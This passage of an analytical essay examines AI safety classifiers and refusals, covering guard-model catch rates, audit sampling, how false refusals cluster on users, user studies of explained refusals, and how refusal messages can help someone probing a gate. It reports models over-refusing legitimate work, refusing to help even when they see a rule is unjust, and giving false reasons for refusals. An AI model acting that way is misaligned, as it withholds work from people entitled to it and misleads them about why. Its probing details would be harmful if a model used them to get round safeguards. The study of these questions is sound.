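Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of cybersecurity violations but only 3.4% of violations based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The smaller of two IBM guard models caught 90% of the cybersecurity violations and 87.8% of the GDPR ones, but only 54.6% of those in code generation. Llama Guard 4 may have missed some of the GDPR violations because Meta didn't build it to detect them. An operator who relied on it to protect personal data would miss those violations either way.

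On the social media examples, half of which were violations, the guards averaged a precision of 70% and a catch rate of 48%. A guard with those averages wrongly flags about 20% of safe examples, so if only 1% of traffic broke the rule, its precision would be about 2%.

Most of the guards did better on full conversations than on single statements or requests, probably because a conversation gives more context. An operator should therefore test the gate on the kind of text it will screen.

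Local language causes guard models to miss unsafe prompts and to flag safe ones. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested guard models on 665 prompts from Taiwan, 133 of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 caught 56.4% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. About 69% of the unsafe prompts it missed used a style of mock question common on Taiwanese forums, in which an insult or a harmful request is phrased as idle curiosity.

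Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, in its stricter setting, wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. In one, the user asked the assistant to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. People in Taiwan discuss such topics every day, though the same prompt might be sensitive elsewhere.

Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard 3 further on about 16,000 Taiwanese prompts. The new version, TWGuard, caught 94% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged one of the 532 safe ones (0.2%). With a sample this small, the true rate of wrong flags could be nearly 0.9%.

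The safe prompts are also a weak test because people cannot have checked most of them. Chu and colleagues scored their collection with two automatic moderation services, then selected fewer than 3,000 real prompts for people to label, but the finished collection contains 16,832 safe prompts. The unchecked ones came from prompts that the services had scored low. If the services missed a violation, the test may count it as safe and record a false positive for a guard that catches it.

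### Auditing both sides of the threshold

Shadow running measures the flag rate on real traffic, such as the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's cascade flagged, before any user gets a false refusal. It can't show how people will respond to refusals, because users who aren't refused have no reason to reword a request and try again.

Reviewers who read only the flagged exchanges can estimate precision but not the catch rate, because every missed violation is among the exchanges that the gate didn't flag. Suppose two gates each flag 1,000 exchanges, and 300 of each gate's flags are violations. These reviewers would rate the gates equally, even if one missed ten violations and the other missed 3,000.

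Reviewers therefore also have to sample the unflagged traffic. In this invented audit of a million exchanges, the threshold is 0.80 and reviewers pick exchanges at random within each score range.

| Score | Exchanges | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more (flagged) | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 300 |
| 0.30 to 0.80 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Below 0.30 | 989,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly 990 |

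The reviewers found 20 violations in 4,000 unflagged exchanges. They deliberately read more of the suspicious exchanges, including one in ten of those that scored between 0.30 and 0.80, so each violation found in that range represents ten. The best estimate is 200 missed violations, which makes the catch rate 300 out of 500, or 60%. Applying the sample's 0.5% violation rate to all 999,000 unflagged exchanges would give about 5,000 missed violations, which is far too many because the sample contains a larger share of suspicious exchanges.

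The exchanges with low scores make this estimate very uncertain. Even with no violations found in 3,000 exchanges, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or about 990 violations among the 989,000. The catch rate could then be as low as 20%, without counting chance variation in the other two samples.

Violations are easier to find in the exchanges just below the threshold, but an unfamiliar kind, such as the mock questions from Taiwan, may get a very low score. A second classifier can search the unflagged traffic for likely misses, but it may miss the same violations as the first. Only a random sample that includes the lowest-scoring exchanges can set an upper limit on how many violations both have missed.

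Reviewers should also see flagged and unflagged exchanges mixed, without their scores, because someone who knows that the gate flagged an exchange may look harder for a violation. At least two people should label each exchange independently, as Röttger and colleagues did with the models' replies, so that the operator can see how often they disagree. The errors they find can go into the next training set, but the operator then needs new exchanges for the next test.

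### Who gets the false refusals

Even at a false refusal rate of 0.05%, someone with 1,200 allowed exchanges in a year has about a 45% chance of at least one false refusal if errors are independent (1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,200 ≈ 0.45).

Errors aren't independent, because a classifier reacts to subjects and wordings that the same person uses repeatedly. If 1,000 users have 1,200 exchanges each, a false refusal rate of 0.05% produces 600 false refusals. If errors were independent, about 450 users would have at least one. But the rate per exchange would be the same if ten biologists had 60 each and the other 990 users had none.

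Small features of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested models on choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of requests that listed the gamble first and 1% of those that listed it second. The refusals came from a safety filter, which gave no reason.

The same filter can affect whole projects. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can simulate an environment in text, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each refused 41% of its items. Across the four Claude models that refused any items, 99.4% of refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. Some of these refusals may have been correct under Anthropic's rules, but a researcher who knew only the average flag rate on live traffic could not have predicted how many items would be refused.

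Biologists are especially likely to face false refusals because their ordinary work involves the pathogens and toxins that the rules on biological weapons mention. They use the same terms every day, so a classifier that mistakes their subject for a threat will do so repeatedly. Developers who set a wide safety margin add to the problem by deliberately blocking such requests. In RefusalBench, individual models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of prompts. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which suggests a few standard responses rather than a fresh judgement of each request.

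How often an AI assistant refuses a biologist's requests depends heavily on the task and the product. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests models on laboratory procedures, reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%.

Clustering also makes averages less certain than they look. In RefusalBench, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Grouping the results by prompt gave a 95% confidence interval of 14.6 to 30.3. Grouping them by model widened it to 5.7 to 77.6, because hundreds of answers from one model provide little evidence about how another will behave.

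An operator can calculate false refusal rates separately for each subject and language, and report what share of all false refusals falls on the most affected 1% of users. These figures can show whether false refusals are concentrated on particular subjects, languages or users, which an average rate can't show.

### Per query, per session and per user

Suppose 10,000 people send a million allowed queries in 100,000 sessions, and the gate wrongly refuses 500 of them. The table compares two ways those refusals could be distributed.

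| Share affected | Each refusal hits a different user | Refusals hit 20 users in 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Sessions | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Users | 5% | 0.2% |

A company could truthfully report the first case as either 0.05% or 5%. Converting one figure into another requires knowing how many queries a typical session contains and how closely the refusals cluster. A rate per user also needs a stated time period, since more people will have had at least one refusal after a year than after a day.

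A query can mean a user's whole request or a single call to the model. An AI agent may call a model dozens of times to complete one request, and a single refusal can stop the whole job. If each call has a 1% chance of a false refusal and errors are independent, about 18% of jobs with 20 calls will have at least one false refusal.

Anthropic has published a rate per query for its cascade and a rate per session for Claude Fable 5, so equal numbers wouldn't mean that the two gates refuse equally often.

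## Whether users take a refusal better when it is explained

When a gate blocks a request, the operator has to decide whether to tell the user why. If it blocks the pupil's question about mustard gas, explaining that the assistant limits its answers about chemical weapons may annoy the pupil less than a bare "I can't help with that". But the pupil may still think the assistant is useless, switch to another one, or hand in an essay with a gap in it.

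An explanation can therefore raise satisfaction with the refusal without changing the user's opinion of the system, choice of system or success at the task. Most studies measure only satisfaction and opinion, using rating scales. None of the studies described here measured whether people completed their task after a refusal.

### Satisfaction with a single refusal

People dislike short refusals that give no reason. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared brief refusals that gave no reason with factual, diverting and opinionated ones. One study covered requests beyond a model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests that a policy restricts. Participants found the brief refusals more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

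*RAW*, a later study of real chat logs, reports that the experiment had only about 105 participants (Kireyev, 2026). The refusals that gave no reason were also shorter, so the result doesn't show how much a reason helps by itself.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment. Their 480 participants, all in the United States, each rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 query-response pairs. Participants picked topics from a list, then saw a question and a reason for asking it. For example, someone might ask how to make fire without matches because they were preparing for a camping trip, or because they might need to destroy evidence of a crime. Participants then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on several seven-point scales.

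Each participant saw four full answers, one direct refusal, one explained refusal, one redirection (which declines but offers something related) and one case of partial compliance. The table shows the difference in score between each kind of refusal and full compliance, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
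|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Full answers scored about 5.5 for satisfaction, explained refusals about 2.8, and direct refusals about 2.1. Giving a reason recovered 22% of the loss in satisfaction (0.77 of 3.45 points) and 58% of the loss in transparency. Participants could see that an explained refusal told them more about the decision, but most of their dissatisfaction remained, presumably because they still had no answer.

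The assigned scenarios weaken these results. A participant who fails to learn how to light a fire loses nothing, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that people stayed in their roles. The questions were also very mild, and few real gates would block ones such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are. Refusing such a question looks absurd, so no explanation can sound very convincing. A toxicologist whom a gate blocks by mistake knows that the subject is sensitive and might find a reason easier to accept.

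### Why partial compliance scores so well

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points, about 41% of the drop from a direct refusal and 53% of the drop from an explained one. The partial answers were deliberately vague, and the instructions to GPT-4o ruled out any statement that something was missing. Zheng and colleagues describe the effect as an illusion of compliance. The result may therefore offer less support than it seems to for the general answers that OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages.

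Participants rated these answers as slightly more transparent than explained refusals, although the assistant admitted to withholding something only in the explained refusals. Some of the high ratings may therefore come from people who didn't notice that the answer was incomplete. In one scenario, a science teacher wanted safe experiments with household chemicals. A teacher who got a few general remarks about reactions might be fairly satisfied at first, but less so after trying to plan a lesson with them. The study stopped after each reply, so it could not measure any later disappointment.

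An operator who adds a line such as "I have left out the quantities" may not get the same ratings. A response with that line might still do better than an explained refusal, because it gives the user some usable information, but this experiment didn't test it.

Zheng and colleagues gave similar requests to nine models and found that they seldom chose partial compliance on their own, using it less often than other ways of refusing. Companies often train models with reward models, which score possible replies automatically. The study included six automatic scorers, most of them reward models. Several ranked partial compliance lowest, and several ranked direct refusals highest when the user's purpose was harmful. Zheng and colleagues consider this a fault in the scorers, since users prefer partial answers. But penalizing vague answers to harmful requests may be right, given how often Uppaal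 and colleagues found general answers unsafe.

### Whether the user's purpose matters

Zheng and colleagues report that the user's motive had a negligible effect, explaining almost none of the variation in satisfaction and 2.3% of the variation in helpfulness, the outcome it affected most. How well the reply matched the participant's expectations explained about 73% of the variation in satisfaction. This is weak evidence that meeting expectations causes satisfaction, though, because participants rated both on the same screen, and someone who dislikes a reply will probably mark it down on both.

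The effect of motive also depended on which requests the chatbots refused. For half the participants, the chatbots answered harmless requests and refused harmful ones. For the other half, they did the reverse. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with harmful purposes reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. But they leave out a separate 0.8-point penalty for the second group. When all the coefficients for each case are added together, their published regression appears to show the opposite.

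With that penalty included, a direct refusal scored about 3.9 points below a full answer to a harmless request when the purpose was harmless, and 3.3 points below it when the purpose was harmful. The gaps were 3.2 and 2.5 points for explained refusals, and about 1.6 points in both cases for partial compliance. Refusals may have lost fewer points when the purpose was harmful because people playing a wrongdoer accepted that a refusal was fair.

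Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction by about three-quarters of a point whether the user's purpose was harmless or harmful. This is useful to an operator who can't tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

### When refusals become frequent

Explaining a refusal may help the first time but become less effective with repetition. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 people in the United States. Each participant read replies to 18 factual questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct, and others were plausible but wrong answers prepared by the researchers. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four.

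In every refusal, the system said it was unable to answer the question. For one of the groups at each frequency, it also explained that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5.

When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues also tested the difference between the two gains directly and found it significant, which is evidence that the frequency of refusals affects how much a reason helps.

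The reasons added no more than seven words, so length probably doesn't account for the gain. That makes this experiment better evidence that people value the reason itself than the two earlier ones were.

Frequency made no difference to the ratings of refusals without a reason. These ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall.

It is less clear why the explanations stopped helping. Participants who saw four explained refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, and may have started to treat them as boilerplate. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this account. Half of the replies their participants saw were refusals, yet the explained refusals still scored 0.77 points higher than the direct ones. Each participant saw only one explained refusal, with a reason written for that particular request. Repeating a stock reason may do more damage than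 refusing often, but neither experiment separates the two effects. The difference matters to operators because writing better reasons is much easier than building a better classifier.

### Wrong answers against refusals

Participants preferred wrong answers to refusals. The averages that Nahar and colleagues report imply satisfaction scores of about 3.8 for correct answers and about 3.0 for wrong ones, while even the best-liked refusals averaged 1.91. Participants also rated the wrong answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones, so they noticed some difference in quality.

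Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that people value a definite answer even when they judge it less accurate. That may be true, but many participants probably believed the wrong answers. The reported averages imply that participants rated wrong answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, just above the middle of the scale. Someone who thinks an answer is probably right has good reason to prefer it to no answer. The study doesn't show that people would choose an answer they knew to be false.

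The preference still creates a problem for companies that train models on user ratings. A model trained that way could learn to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Satisfaction scores, like complaints, would push the operator of a refusal gate towards a higher threshold. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone with a harmful purpose.

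### Opinion of the system

After the 18 replies, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the system as a whole on 13 items, including competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Neither refusals nor explanations changed these ratings significantly, even though participants had rated individual refusals very low. With about 120 people in each of the five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

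Participants who scored high on need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, did mind the refusals. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the systems that did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and so more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Participants rated answers from the systems that declined questions they couldn't answer as no more accurate than answers from the system that never refused. An operator can't assume that visible refusals will make the rest of the product look more reliable.

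Zheng and colleagues found a much larger effect on people's willingness to use a chatbot again. Willingness fell by 2.98 points after a direct refusal and 2.19 after an explained one. The two studies may not conflict, because Zheng and colleagues asked about future use immediately after each reply, while Nahar and colleagues asked after a whole session in which most replies were answers. The effect of a refusal may weaken considerably within half an hour.

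That recovery is less likely when people depend on the assistant. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 people who used language models for support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

In the interviews, users described both blunt refusals and gentle changes of subject as a break in a relationship they relied on. One man said it felt like losing a friend. A woman who had felt shamed by blunt refusals came to prefer them because she could at least recognize them. She called the gentler kind "camouflage" and said it made the assistant's ordinary voice harder to trust.

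Her objection is relevant to both earlier experiments. Participants liked Wester and colleagues' diverting refusals and Zheng and colleagues' vague partial answers, but they saw them in short tests. Someone who talks to an assistant every day has time to learn to recognise evasion. One interview can't show how common her reaction is, but it suggests that ratings from short sessions may favour evasive replies.

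The users generally preferred refusals that cited the system's limits over ones that seemed to blame them. This may help explain why the reasons worked in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" attributes the failure entirely to the system. A reason that mentions weapons or crime may sound like an accusation, especially to someone with a legitimate question.

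Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to whether a refusal helped the user. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened earlier. Participants in the survey rated the effects of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. The average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term ones. These averages are rough because the sample was small, only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the scenarios came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit.

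### Choice of system

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site later renamed LMArena, come closer than ratings to showing whether people would choose a different assistant. Users enter a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch's *LLM content moderation and user satisfaction* (2025) used about 50,000 of these votes. According to Kireyev's summary, refusals on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%.

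The drop is large, but some of it may come from the prompts. When one model refuses a request, the other often refuses too, which gives the voter little reason to pick a winner. Pasch made no causal adjustment for differences between prompts. The two percentages also don't show how much of the drop an explanation would reverse.

Voting for a rival answer is also much easier than switching to another assistant, because the answer is already on the screen and the voter doesn't have to open another account, move files or pay for a second subscription. In real chat logs, Kireyev found that for about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. It had no clear effect for the rest.

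In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used LMArena votes to estimate how people choose between safe and risky prompts and between competing models. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open ones, but they also refused more often, which let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could therefore strengthen the proprietary companies.

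For a single operator, this means a refusal can lose the user without preventing the harm. Suppose half the people who ask for something forbidden take the request to an open model that is good enough to help. Refusing then prevents only half the harm, so if a missed violation is as bad as 999 false refusals, the threshold for refusing should rise from 0.001 to about 0.002. The argument is much weaker for the most serious harms. If only the strongest models can give real help with a biological weapon, a refusal that sends the user to a weaker one still prevents most of the damage.

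### What the ratings mean for the threshold

An explanation makes a false refusal less unpleasant, which in principle allows a slightly lower threshold. On the satisfaction scale that Zheng and colleagues used, an explained refusal was 0.78 times as bad as a direct one. In the cost rule, that lowers the threshold from 0.001 to about 0.0008. Even this small change is probably too large, because the rating measures how people feel about a refusal and leaves out much of what they lose, such as the pupil's help with finishing the essay, which an explanation doesn't provide.

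The same calculation makes partial compliance 0.41 times as bad for users as a direct refusal, compared with the invented figure of 0.3 used earlier to set two thresholds. If general answers still prevent 80% of the harm, they are the best choice at probabilities between about 0.0005 and 0.0029, a narrower range than the earlier 0.0004 to 0.0035. An operator who tells users that something is missing would need a new estimate.

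Reducing the number of refusals raises satisfaction more than explaining them does. The table gives average satisfaction across all 18 replies in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. They report the averages for no refusals and for two explained refusals. The other three are estimates that assume the remaining answers kept the same average rating, which fits their finding that refusals didn't change satisfaction with other replies.

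| Refusals in 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.38 | Not applicable |
| Two | 3.14 | 3.21 |
| Four | 2.90 | 2.94 |

Going from four unexplained refusals to two raises the average by 0.24 points, while explaining all four raises it by 0.04. An operator with a wide safety margin therefore can't expect a good message to make up for the extra refusals. But half of the answers that replaced refusals in this experiment were wrong, and participants still preferred them to the refusals. The table also leaves out the harm from missed violations. Nahar and colleagues warn against relaxing a refusal policy just because users are dissatisfied.

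The result may not carry over to refusal gates, because these refusals were due to missing knowledge, whereas a gate withholds an answer the assistant might be able to give. Users may resent that more, or they may accept it more readily if they agree with the rule. Wester and colleagues included refusals based on policy, and Zheng and colleagues used requests that raised safety concerns, so there is some evidence that giving reasons also helps with refusals of this kind. Neither experiment varied how often the same person saw an explained refusal.

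Refusals were also far more common than in most deployed systems. Even the lower rate, two in 18, is more than 200 times the rate at which Anthropic's cascade flagged queries (0.05%). Most users of such a system will rarely see a refusal and may never see the same explanation often enough to tire of it.

The higher rate is realistic for some people, because false refusals are concentrated in certain kinds of work. A researcher working on a project like GlobeBench, where two Claude models each refused 41% of the items, would be refused more often than anyone in the experiment. If the result holds for rule-based refusals, a stock explanation will help these users least. They need a more accurate classifier, or a rule that allows their work.

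It will be hard to test in a laboratory whether explanations help when refusals are as rare as they are in ordinary use. If refusals occurred in 0.05% of replies, 600 participants reading 18 replies each would see about five refusals in total. Researchers have to make refusals artificially common to get enough ratings, but the benefit of an explanation seems to depend on how often refusals occur.

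## Writing the refusal message and testing it

When a gate blocks the pupil's question about mustard gas, the operator could show a message like this: "An automatic safeguard for chemical weapons stopped this answer because the question resembled requests we don't allow. It sometimes stops harmless questions too. Our guide to the history of gas warfare may help, or you can ask for a review." The message says that a safeguard stopped the answer, names the category, gives a reason, and offers an alternative and an appeal.

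Each part of the refusal message can help someone the gate has wrongly refused, but it may also teach something to a person who is probing the gate (sending it requests to find out what gets through).

### What each part gives away

If the refusal message says that a safeguard acted, the user has no reason to blame the assistant or a bad connection. Some users get no message. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and about 2% of the time a provider's filter blocked the request and returned no text. Saying that a safeguard acted tells someone probing it little, since the missing answer already shows that the request failed. At most they learn whether a classifier or the assistant refused. Users can't work around a safeguard or complain about it if the operator conceals that it acted, as Anthropic at first did with one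 on Claude Fable 5.

The category shows the user what kind of mistake the gate may have made. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process and sees the category "violence" will see that the gate misread the question and can reword it. A broad category is much less useful. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion on the forum of the software maker Discourse, one participant argued that a notice calling a post "inappropriate" needs more detail, because otherwise people will insist that the post was fine.

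Naming the category in a refusal message tells someone who asked openly about nerve agents nothing new, but it shows someone who disguised the request whether the gate detected the subject. Hiding the category from ordinary users would not keep it from a determined person with a developer account, though, because Anthropic usually sends it to the developers who build on Claude.

Users can learn from a reason what to change. From "We can explain how the gas injures people, but not how to make it", the pupil learns which questions are allowed. This reason states the rule, which many companies publish anyway. A reason that points to the words that raised the violation score would be far more useful to someone probing the classifier, because it describes how the classifier works.

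A classifier can't write an alternative, so the operator has to prepare one for each category or ask a model to write one. A prepared link reveals almost no dangerous information, but an answer written by a model might include the harmful details. Uppaal and colleagues found that many general answers did.

An appeal helps users when rewording a request fails, and it gives the operator a possible false refusal to check. Someone testing what the assistant will refuse could use appeals to learn what reviewers allow, but this would be slow, and the operator can limit appeals per account.

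### When the risk of probing justifies a vague message

People probing a gate can learn more from each attempt when the refusal message is more detailed. For example, if the gate refuses two wordings of the same request and prints a score for each, they can see which wording came closer to passing, which they couldn't learn from bare refusals.

The cost of this has to be set against the benefit to people the gate has wrongly refused. Let g be how much a better message helps one of them, measured in false refusals, and d how much it raises a violator's chance of eventually getting the answer. The better message is worthwhile when

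(1 − precision) × g > precision × d × C_missed

In the million-exchange example, the gate with the lower threshold blocked 1,000 allowed requests and 95 violations. If the message makes each false refusal a tenth less bad, the total benefit equals avoiding 100 false refusals. If a missed violation is as bad as 999 false refusals, the message is worthwhile only if it raises a violator's chance of success by less than about 0.1 percentage points. If a missed violation is as bad as ten false refusals, the limit is about 10.5 percentage points.

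The probing argument is strong for grave harms and weak for mild ones. An operator can hardly measure a difference of 0.1 points, so it has to judge each part of the message by its content. Naming a category that the person asked about openly should barely raise their chance of success, but showing the score or the triggering words could raise it a good deal. An operator can therefore name the category and offer an appeal, even for questions about weapons, while leaving out the score and the triggering words.

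The main reply to the probing argument is that vague messages also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In this example, more than nine in ten of those who read the message had asked for something allowed. A vague message probably hinders them more than it hinders a determined attacker, because the attacker can make up for it with more attempts, while the pupil may give up after one.

### Why the stated reason may be false

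In that example, "A safeguard flagged your request" would be true for all 1,095 people, but "Your request breaks our rules" would be false for 1,000 of them. A classifier returns a score and sometimes a category, and neither shows that the user did anything wrong or explains how the classifier reached its result. If the operator writes a one-sentence explanation for each category, it has to be accurate for every exchange the gate might block under that category.

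The assistant can't reliably tell the pupil why the answer stopped unless the operator passes on the classifier's result. Otherwise, it has only the text of the conversation. It might guess that the description of injuries was too graphic, when the classifier had actually flagged chemical weapons. The pupil would then remove the wrong part of the question.

The wording of a refusal can also mislead. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in training data and chatbots, divides them into those where the model can't do what the user asks and those where it shouldn't. "I can't help with that" could mean either. A user who thinks the assistant lacks the ability may look for a more capable one.

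Even when an assistant refuses by itself, its stated reason may have little to do with the cause of the refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small open models on refusals that opened with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gave a reason. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. It said it couldn't provide information that might cause harm, and advised caution when handling balloons.

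To see what the model was responding to, Kim and Kim measured which words in a prompt most affected its uncertainty about how to begin the reply. In 48 of the 79 harmless XSTest questions they inspected, the influential words were ones that sounded risky. In another 24, the words had no bearing on the content, and in only seven they reflected what the question meant. The model's statement about harm may therefore have been a standard sentence that followed after the words "blow up" triggered a refusal.

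A second experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Kim and Kim put the stock statement only in training refusals of requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. For "steal", the share fell from 64% to 52%. The share for other words mostly stayed the same, although the model answered fewer harmless questions about money in every version. Each percentage is based on only 50 questions, and the drop for "kill" was three questions.

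In these cases the word itself caused some of the refusals. If someone asked where to shoot a good photo and the model called the request dangerous, it would be giving a false reason. Kim and Kim didn't check the stated reasons in this experiment or ask the models why they had refused, so the evidence on whether models do this is indirect. An operator can avoid giving false reasons by limiting the message to what the system recorded (that a safeguard acted and which category it returned) and adding that the safeguard makes mistakes.

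### Training on reasons without the stock refusal

The main aim of the same study was to reduce false refusals. Kim and Kim took 256 refusals from a safety dataset and made several versions of each, changing as little of the text as possible. They then trained the same models on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of harmful requests.

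| What the training refusals contained | Harmless XSTest questions answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal statement raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 71%, while writing the statement in 15 different styles raised it to 55%. Opening with "Thank you for asking!" lowered the share nearly as much as the stock statement did, even though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. This suggests that a model trained on the same opening after every harmful request can learn to produce it in response to a few alarming words, without learning what makes the requests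 harmful.

Kim and Kim describe the loss of safety as rare. On four sets of requests designed to get past safeguards, the model trained on reasons alone did about as well as the one trained on both parts, but it answered three times as many of the MaliciousInstruct requests. Suppose an assistant receives ten harmless requests that look dangerous for every violation, and the rates from XSTest and MaliciousInstruct apply. For every 100 violations, the model trained on reasons alone would make 320 fewer false refusals and miss four more violations. The new training would be worthwhile if a missed violation were less bad than 80 false refusals. With the AdvBench rates, it would prevent the same number of false refusals without any extra missed violations.

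These were small models with little safety training, and a large company's assistant may not respond the same way. The result also doesn't apply directly to a gate, because a gate's classifier doesn't learn to write refusals. But it shows that if developers later train a model on a refusal message, the message can affect more than the person who reads it.

Leaving out the statement of refusal can also confuse users. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on reasons alone replied that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help, but never said that it was refusing. A developer could keep the statement out of the training data and have the application add it instead, but the application would first have to recognise the reply as a refusal.

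### Informing the user without blaming them

Li and colleagues built a system for classifying refusals, drawing on research into how people say no to one another. In their system, a refusal takes a negative stance if it presents the request or the user's intent as wrong. "It is wrong to ask about chemical weapons" takes a negative stance because it accuses the user, while "This question falls under our rules on chemical weapons" does not, because it only informs the user that the request falls into a forbidden category.

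They also sorted refusals by the reason given. Of 2,461 refusals, 70% cited ethics, harm or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's own rules and 1% claimed the model lacked the ability. A language model did the sorting, and it matched the human labels for negative stance in 91% of the refusals used to check it. The table shows seven of the 16 models.

| Model | Gave no reason | Took a negative stance | Apologised | Supplied an alternative |
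|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 4% | 94% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 55% | 40% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 61% | 4% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 10% | 78% | 25% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 82% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 91% | 4% | 67% |

The older models rarely blamed the user, mostly because their refusals had almost no content. The newer ones nearly always gave a reason, usually a moral one. They were also more likely to offer an alternative, and GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped apologising.

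All 200 prompts were harmful, so some of this criticism was deserved. The study doesn't show how the models word mistaken refusals. But a model that can't distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner may well give both the same message, and the toxicologist would have good reason to resent it.

Criticism can also be out of place when the model is right to refuse. About 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide and self-harm took a negative stance, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Some replies classified as sympathetic, including replies to violent or sexual requests, implied that the user might be mentally ill. Li and colleagues point out that this can be as judgemental as open criticism. They did not measure how users reacted, but the people Tang and colleagues interviewed generally preferred refusals that cited the system's limits.

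Li and colleagues see a refusal that cites the system's rules as a way for the model to shift responsibility. That objection is fair when the model itself decided to refuse. But when a classifier blocked the answer, the classifier and the operator's rule were responsible, so a message that cites them is more accurate and less insulting than a moral judgement.

### When the rule is the problem

Citing a rule explains a refusal but doesn't show that the rule is good. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how models respond when users ask for help breaking rules that don't deserve to be followed. In one kind of case, a tenant wants to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families. A language model wrote 1,290 cases, and automatic checks removed those in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. Some cases involved fair rules, for comparison.

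Across 18 configurations, models declined to give usable help in 75.4% of the cases where the rule was unjust, absurd, illegitimate or unfairly applied, or where the user had a good reason to break it. Many of these requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in other hands, such as how to defeat a security system. The models still declined 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for such knowledge.

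Grok 4 helped most often, in 58% of these cases, but it also helped people break fair rules in 33.5% of the comparison cases. The GPT-5.4 models refused about 90% of the time. Neither result shows much ability to tell good rules from bad ones, though on average the models helped far less often when the rule was fair (4.2% of the time).

The models discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but usually still refused. That figure is probably too high, because the automatic judge found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about whether a rule is legitimate, but that this reasoning doesn't control whether they refuse. If so, a thoughtful explanation is weak evidence that the model based its decision on careful reasoning.

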